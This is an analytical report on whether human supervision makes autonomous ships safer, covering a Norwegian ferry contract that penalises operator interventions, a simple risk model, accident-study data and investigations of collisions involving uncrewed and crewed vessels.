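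According to Teknisk Ukeblad, the company has to log every human intervention. In 2027, at least 10% of departures must take place without one, and the company must also complete five consecutive days without any. By 2034, the requirements rise to 80% of departures and 20 consecutive days. If the company falls too far short, it loses NOK 12 million, an amount that increases each year. The deductions could total NOK 240 million over the contract.

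Aalberg and Alsos expect everyone to intervene in clear danger, whatever the penalty. In doubtful cases, such as when someone has a vague feeling that something is wrong, they think the penalties would make people slower to take control. They accept that the administration probably wants to push companies towards better technology. But in their earlier research, crews felt pressure from ferry contracts and adjusted to it, for instance by sailing a little faster to keep to the timetable.

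The article argues for its warning without testing it, so nobody has yet measured whether captains hesitate under this contract. The survey of 1,009 officers covered trust in autonomous ships, not this hesitation. The prediction is still plausible, and the terms of the contract suggest that the effect would be strongest in 2034, late in a run. In 2027, nine departures in ten can include an intervention, so one more would matter little. In 2034, only one in five can, and an intervention on the 19th day of a 20-day run would presumably mean starting the run again.

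The contract also discourages practice. Aalberg and Alsos note that operators may want to take control just to maintain their skills, and the log would count this as an intervention. During a 20-day run, operators could not practise on the ferry at all.

Unnecessary interventions can be dangerous, as the experiment with deck officers showed, so there is some reason to discourage them. But the officers who created danger in that experiment had not noticed their mistake, so a penalty would probably not have helped them choose better. It would more likely have made them intervene less often, including when they were right to intervene.

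A simulator study could test this by telling half the participants that each intervention reduces a bonus, then comparing how often the two groups miss a real problem and how often they intervene unnecessarily. The situations would have to be ambiguous, because participants would probably not hesitate in obvious danger.

The administration could exempt interventions that operators make for safety or practice, and have an independent reviewer judge the technology from the logs. Counting only the times the system signalled for help would be a poor substitute, because the company could then improve its figures by making the system slower to signal.

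## Whether human oversight makes ships safer

The Norwegian ferry contract treats each intervention as a failing, while IMO's MASS Code treats the ability to intervene as a safeguard. Either view can be right, because an operator who takes control may prevent one accident and cause another. Whether oversight reduces risk overall depends on both the machine's error rate and the operator's skill.

### Two different comparisons

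The claim that human oversight makes ships safer can mean two things. It can mean that a ship with an autonomous navigation system has fewer accidents with a supervisor than without one, which is the comparison a government needs when deciding whether to require a supervisor. It can also mean that the supervised ship has fewer accidents than a conventional ship whose officers keep the watch themselves, which is the comparison a company needs if it wants to replace a bridge crew.

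If a supervised ferry has a better safety record than a conventional one, the supervisor may be the reason, but the software might have done just as well alone. Finding out requires comparing the supervised ferry with one that runs the same software unsupervised. Both comparisons also need the same route, traffic and weather, because a ferry in a sheltered fjord will have fewer accidents than a coaster in the English Channel, whether a person or software is steering.

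### A model with four numbers

Suppose an encounter is any meeting with another vessel or a hazard that calls for a decision. Four numbers then describe a supervised ship:

- *e* is the share of encounters in which the machine makes a dangerous error.
- *c* is the share of those errors that the human corrects.
- *w* is the share of the other encounters in which the human intervenes needlessly.
- *h* is the share of needless interventions that create a danger.

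Without a supervisor, the risk per encounter is simply *e*. With one, it is

*e(1 − c) + (1 − e)wh*

The first term covers the errors that the human fails to correct, and the second covers the dangers that the human creates.

Suppose the human corrects 60% of the machine's errors (*c* = 0.6) and intervenes needlessly in 2% of the encounters the machine handles correctly (*w* = 0.02), and that 5% of these needless interventions create a danger (*h* = 0.05). If the machine makes a dangerous error in 1% of encounters, it makes 1,000 in 100,000 encounters, and the human leaves 400 of them uncorrected. The human also intervenes needlessly 1,980 times and creates 99 dangers. That leaves 499 dangerous encounters, so supervision roughly halves the risk, from 1% to about 0.5%.

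If the machine errs only once in 1,000 encounters, it makes 100 errors in 100,000 encounters, and the human fails to correct 40 of them. But the human still creates about 100 new dangers by interrupting encounters the machine was handling well, because there are about as many of those as before. Supervision now raises the risk from 0.10% to 0.14%.

| Machine's dangerous errors | Risk without a supervisor | Risk with a supervisor |
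|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.00% | 0.50% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.50% | 0.30% |
| 1 in 600 | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.10% |

With these inputs, the supervisor improves safety only if the machine errs more than about once in 600 encounters. In general, the break-even error rate is *e = wh ÷ (c + wh)*.

The risk with a supervisor never falls below about 0.1%, however good the software becomes, because the human adds that much risk (2% × 5%). At one software error in 1,000, even an operator alert enough to correct every error would leave a risk of 0.10%, the same as having no operator. Halving the needless interventions instead would lower the risk to 0.09%. Designers could also make needless interventions less harmful, for instance by letting the operator choose only among manoeuvres that the software has checked, but the operator could then correct fewer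 errors when the software is wrong.

Comparing a supervised ship with a conventional ship can give a different answer from comparing it with the same ship unsupervised. Suppose a conventional crew leaves 0.3% of encounters dangerous. At one machine error in 100, supervision halves the risk, but the supervised ship is still more dangerous than the conventional one. At one in 1,000, supervision makes the ship less safe than it would be without it, but the supervised ship has less than half the risk of the conventional one.

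#### Which inputs anyone has measured

None of these numbers comes from ships in service, and experiments have measured *c* and *w* only in small groups. The seven deck officers in the Norwegian simulator missed at least a quarter of the necessary interventions, so their *c* was at most 0.75 and the assumed 0.6 is plausible. They also intervened in at least a quarter of the runs that did not need it, more than ten times the 2% assumed for *w*. But half of the plans they saw were bad, so they had good reason to distrust the system. If operators in service intervened unnecessarily that often, supervision would help only when the machine erred in more than about 2% of encounters.

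The evidence about *h* is limited to a few cases, such as the two officers in that experiment whose unnecessary interventions brought the ship dangerously close to another vessel. No company appears to have published *e* for an autonomous ship in commercial service.

The numbers also depend on one another. An operator who has seen the machine succeed hundreds of times will probably watch less closely, so *c* falls, as it did on the *Royal Majesty*. If *c* dropped to 0.3 at one error in 1,000, the risk with a supervisor would be 0.17%. But the same trust might also reduce needless interventions to one in 200, and the risk would then be 0.095%, slightly lower than with no supervisor. Settling the question requires data, but in this model the rate of needless interventions matters most for a good system.

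### A hundred accidents without a crew

The model leaves out fires, floods and breakdowns, in which people on board do much more than watch the traffic. Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017), in *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, included them in a study of 100 official accident reports from 1990 to 2015. For each accident, they considered whether it would have been more or less likely on an uncrewed ship, and whether its consequences would have been better or worse if it had happened anyway. They imagined a ship that sails by itself and calls an operator ashore at the point where, in the real accident, an officer called the master or an alarm went off.

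To judge likelihood, they sorted the causes of each accident into 21 categories and decided for each category whether removing the crew would help. They counted hardware faults against the uncrewed ship, because nobody aboard could maintain or adjust the equipment, and bad passage planning in its favour, because both software and people ashore could check the plan. If an accident had causes of both kinds, they went by the most direct one.

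| Type of accident | Reports | Less likely without a crew | More likely | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 47 | 16 | 37 |

Nearly all of the benefit is in navigation. Of the 52 groundings and collisions, 40 become less likely and four more likely. Of the other 48 accidents, seven become less likely and 12 more likely.

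The results are worse for the consequences of accidents. The researchers judged that 16 of the 24 fires and six of the nine floods would have done more damage with nobody aboard. When cargo exploded on the container ship *Charlotte Maersk* in 2010, the crew rigged hoses, cooled the surrounding structure and opened containers to put out small fires inside them. Controlling the fire took 24 hours, even with help from other ships and an aircraft. An operator ashore could have done almost none of the crew's work. In five other fires, an uncrewed ship might have fared better, because crew members had died or gone missing and their colleagues delayed flooding the space with carbon dioxide. An uncrewed ship also puts no crew at risk, which Wróbel and colleagues consider the greatest advantage.

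The study helps show where a crew matters, but it provides little evidence on whether supervision works. The researchers assumed that the ship's systems would handle most conditions properly and detect unexpected situations in ample time. This assumption, which they call somewhat idealistic, excludes the late alerts and silent failures that make supervision difficult. They also rated only about 30% of their results as having low uncertainty.

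Groundings and collisions made up 52% of the sample but 73% of accidents worldwide in 2011–2013. Weighting the results to match the worldwide share would raise the proportion of accidents that become less likely from 47% to about 60%. This correction is rough because the researchers deliberately left out many groundings in narrow channels, where an uncrewed ship might do worse.

A more serious problem is that the sample contains only accidents that people failed to prevent. Suppose crews meet 1,000 hazards, handle 990 safely and have ten accidents. A machine might avoid seven of those ten and look much safer than the crews. But if it failed to handle 20 of the other 990 hazards, it would have 23 accidents instead of ten. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess how crews help prevent accidents, because data on prevented accidents are not public.

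### Accidents with uncrewed craft

Official investigations of uncrewed vessels avoid the need to imagine what would have happened, but so far they concern very small craft.

On 10 August 2024, a motor yacht doing about 20 knots ran over a research craft on Lake Erie. The craft, a SeaTrac SP-48 belonging to the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, was 4.8 metres long, and only about 30 centimetres of its hull showed above the water, in waves about a metre high. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*, the remote pilot was working from home, and the craft's navigation cameras were off. The yacht's radar and its receiver for other vessels' position broadcasts were also off, which is legal for a boat of that size. The yacht's operator, who had been boating for six decades, suffered minor injuries.

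The craft was in a mode that returned it to its set position if it drifted more than 46 metres away. This mode did nothing to avoid approaching boats, so the pilot was the only means of avoiding a collision. With the cameras on, a pilot who noticed the yacht half a mile away would have had 90 seconds to respond. The NTSB found passive monitoring insufficient in an area that recreational boats often use. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) reports that the board recommended that NOAA match its monitoring to the craft's actual level of autonomy, operating area and mode.

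This principle is sensible, and the model supports it. A machine that cannot avoid anything errs in every encounter with a vessel on a collision course, so an attentive human can do a lot of good and little harm. The accident is strong evidence that such a craft needs real supervision, but it doesn't show how often an attentive supervisor would prevent a collision, because nobody was watching the water.

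The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) has not yet published its conclusions from the second investigation. On 19 September 2025, the crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* collided with *X18*, an uncrewed survey craft 4.58 metres long, in a wind farm off eastern England. *X18* sank, and *Iceni Legend* took on water but reached port. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) records clear skies, a low sun and a swell of half a metre. The investigators have considered whether the two vessels could see and communicate with each other, but the interim report does not assign a cause. Until the final report appears, the accident should not count as evidence for or against remote supervision.

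In both collisions, a crewed vessel struck a tiny craft that was hard to see. A coastal cargo ship is far more visible, so it does not face this danger, though a vessel of any size could be poorly monitored.

The US Navy's trials involved larger risks and more people close by. In August 2025, Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled during a test off California the month before. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes video of the second boat approaching at high speed while the first lies still. In another test a few weeks earlier, the captain of a support boat ended up in the water.

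The July collision suggests that people dealing with one vessel may do little to protect it from another. An operator ashore may have a similar problem when more than one ship needs help at once. But the vessels were fast military prototypes in a demonstration, and navies test such boats to find their faults. The collision is therefore almost no evidence of how often a certified cargo ship would need a human to step in.

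People can also decide to exceed the limits that designers set for a vessel. CHIRP's *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes*, an anonymous case from a confidential reporting programme, describes a survey craft whose mission was extended into bad weather for commercial reasons, despite the marine team's concerns. The extension took the craft beyond its planned limits, and it capsized in busy water on the way home. CHIRP asks whether the managers accepted more risk because nobody was aboard. The people supervising the craft needed the authority to bring it home. Better training would not have helped, because they had already judged the danger correctly.

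### The record of human watchkeeping

Conventional ships provide a much longer list of failures. Two accidents in 2025 involved officers who were alone on the bridge.

The container ship *NCL Salten* was doing about 16 knots when it ran ashore near Trondheim on 22 May. *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the second officer admitted falling asleep on watch and faced a charge of negligent navigation. None of the other 15 people on board was in a position to notice. The officer said no alarm had sounded, and inspectors confirmed that the bridge watch alarm was off (The Maritime Executive, 2025).

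The *Solong* was sailing a regular route in the North Sea on 10 March when it struck the *Stena Immaculate*, a tanker anchored off the Humber estuary. One person died, according to MAIB's *Solong and Stena Immaculate interim report published* (2025). The master of the *Solong* had been alone on watch since 07:00, and the collision happened at 09:47 at about 16 knots, The Maritime Executive reports. Investigators found that visibility varied between a quarter of a mile and two miles and that neither ship had a dedicated lookout, according to gCaptain. Crowley, which manages the tanker, pointed out that watch requirements differ for a ship at anchor.

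The master did not act, despite probably having enough time. Looking out of the window might have given very little warning, since a ship at 16 knots covers two miles in seven and a half minutes and a quarter of a mile in 56 seconds. But the tanker, loaded with about 220,000 barrels of aviation fuel, had been in the same place since the evening before, and radar can detect a ship of that size in fog.

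These cases are good evidence that software could prevent some accidents that human watchkeepers do not. A system that compares the ship's track with the chart would have detected the shore ahead of the *NCL Salten*, and a large anchored ship is one of the easier things for a collision-avoidance system to detect. The accidents therefore support automation over a conventional crew, but they do not support adding a human supervisor to the automation, because both watchkeepers failed to stay attentive, which is also the supervisor's main task.

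Some accidents on crewed ships have causes other than inattention. Five people died when the *Verity* sank after colliding with the *Polesie* in the German Bight in October 2023. According to Baird Maritime's *MAIB publishes report on deadly collision between two cargo ships*, both watchkeepers were willing to pass too close, and neither took clear action in ample time. Software with a fixed minimum passing distance might have turned the ship earlier, if its designers had chosen a suitable distance.

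The same investigation criticised the traffic service ashore, whose staff watch ships on screens and advise them by radio. Their intervention was late and inappropriate, and it did not help. Unlike a remote operator, a traffic officer cannot steer a ship, so the comparison is imperfect, but this is one of the few cases in which investigators have examined an attempt by someone ashore to prevent a collision.

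Extra people do not guarantee a proper lookout either. The US Coast Guard cutter *Winslow Griesser* had a full crew when it collided with a small boat off Puerto Rico in 2022, and one person died. NTSB's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* (2023) attributes the collision to both vessels' failure to keep a proper lookout.

#### Software that supervises the human

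Accidents like those of the *NCL Salten* and the *Solong* support another arrangement at least as well, in which an officer navigates and software supervises, raising an alarm when the officer seems to have missed something. A false alarm does not turn the ship, so it is much less likely to create a danger than a human who needlessly takes the controls.

Suppose again that a conventional crew leaves 0.3% of encounters dangerous. If alarms led the crew to correct 60% of these, the risk would fall to 0.12%, slightly below the 0.14% for a human supervising a machine that errs once in 1,000 encounters. These figures are only illustrative. Too many false alarms would also make officers ignore the real ones. The *NCL Salten* also had an alarm of this kind, but nobody had switched it on. An alarm that starts whenever the ship is under way would be a cheap improvement. However, adding alarms to a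 conventional crew does not save on crew, so companies have less reason to develop this arrangement than to move the navigator ashore.

### What the records leave out

Nobody can make the first comparison from accident statistics, because there is no group of unsupervised ships to compare with. In 2024, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cited IMO as saying that all current commercial uses should have a human in control or able to take control. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that when an autonomous ship goes a year without an accident, its record does not show how much of that is due to the automation and how much to the human supervisor.

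Successful rescues are also missing. When an operator corrects a bad turn in time, there is no accident to investigate, and at most an entry in a company's log. That entry looks the same whether or not the software would have recovered by itself a few seconds later. The Norwegian ferry contract will produce counts of interventions, but the counts alone won't show which ones were necessary.

Trials usually take place in easier conditions than normal service. The Norwegian operator who watched three ships from shore had bridge teams aboard all of them, and the Japanese ferry has experienced crew who can override the system by hand. If an officer on the bridge stops a dangerous turn before the operator ashore notices it, the trial ends without an accident, and the operator seems more capable of supervising alone than they are. Companies also tend to start on short, familiar routes, where the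 machine makes fewer errors and so seems better than it is. A company that removes the crew and extends the route at the same time loses both advantages.

The accident reports can't be turned into accident rates because there are no matching figures for hours sailed or encounters with other vessels. Two collisions with survey craft could mean that the technology is dangerous, or they could be rare events among a very large number of safe voyages. Even the authorities may not know how many uncrewed vessels are operating. In July 2026, the US Coast Guard said it had found several uncrewed operations near major West Coast ports that nobody had coordinated with the local port authorities, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels*. Accidents can also stay out of public view, as the Navy's collision did until Reuters obtained the videos.

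One recent programme nearly provides useful exposure data. The Coast Guard operated six ten-metre Saildrone vessels on the Great Lakes between April and November 2026. Human pilots in control centres supervised them around the clock, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026). The summary describes the weather data and surveillance the vessels provided, but does not give the number of interventions or near misses.

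If all six were out for seven months, they sailed for about 1,260 vessel-days. Even if they had no collisions, the upper 95% confidence limit on the collision rate would be one every 420 vessel-days. For a vessel that sails 300 days a year, that is a collision every 17 months, which no shipping company would accept. A season without collisions is therefore encouraging, but far from enough to show that the vessels are safe. Interventions and near misses are more frequent than collisions, so researchers could learn much more from the same 1,260 days if these were published.

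### How much data would settle it

The amount of data needed to detect a supervisor's effect depends on how good the automation is. With the model's inputs, a machine that errs once in 100 encounters has a risk of 1% alone and 0.5% with a supervisor. A trial would need about 4,700 encounters with a supervisor and 4,700 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the machine errs once in 1,000 encounters, the risk is 0.10% alone and 0.14% with a supervisor. Because this difference is much smaller, the trial would need about 117,000 encounters in each group. A ferry with 20 encounters a day would need 16 years of sailing for each group.

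Harm from supervising a good system is therefore very hard to detect, although it is fairly easy to show that supervision helps a poor one. Regulators may keep requiring a supervisor for years after the supervisor has stopped being useful, without seeing any sign of it in the accident record. This mistake would be less serious than removing a supervisor who is still needed. In the example, supervising a good system needlessly adds 0.04 percentage points of risk, while removing the supervisor from a poor one adds half a percentage point.

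For now, that difference favours keeping the supervisor. No company has shown that its system errs less than once in several hundred encounters in all the conditions it will meet, and until a system meets that standard, a reasonably competent human probably does more good than harm. The argument for a supervisor is strongest for simple automation like that of the craft on Lake Erie, and for operators who get minutes of warning. It is weakest for a well-tested system in open water whose operator can take over the steering whenever something looks odd.

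Simulation could provide a comparison group, since nobody would let hundreds of cargo ships sail unsupervised to create one. After each intervention, a company could use the logs that IMO's Code calls for to replay the encounter in a simulator with the same traffic, leaving the software in control. If the software passes the other ship safely, the intervention was needless, and if it does not, the human corrected a real error. The other vessels might have behaved differently had the ship not turned, so the company would need to run the replay with several versions of their movements. It should also replay a sample of encounters in which nobody intervened, some of which may have ended well only because the other ship gave way.
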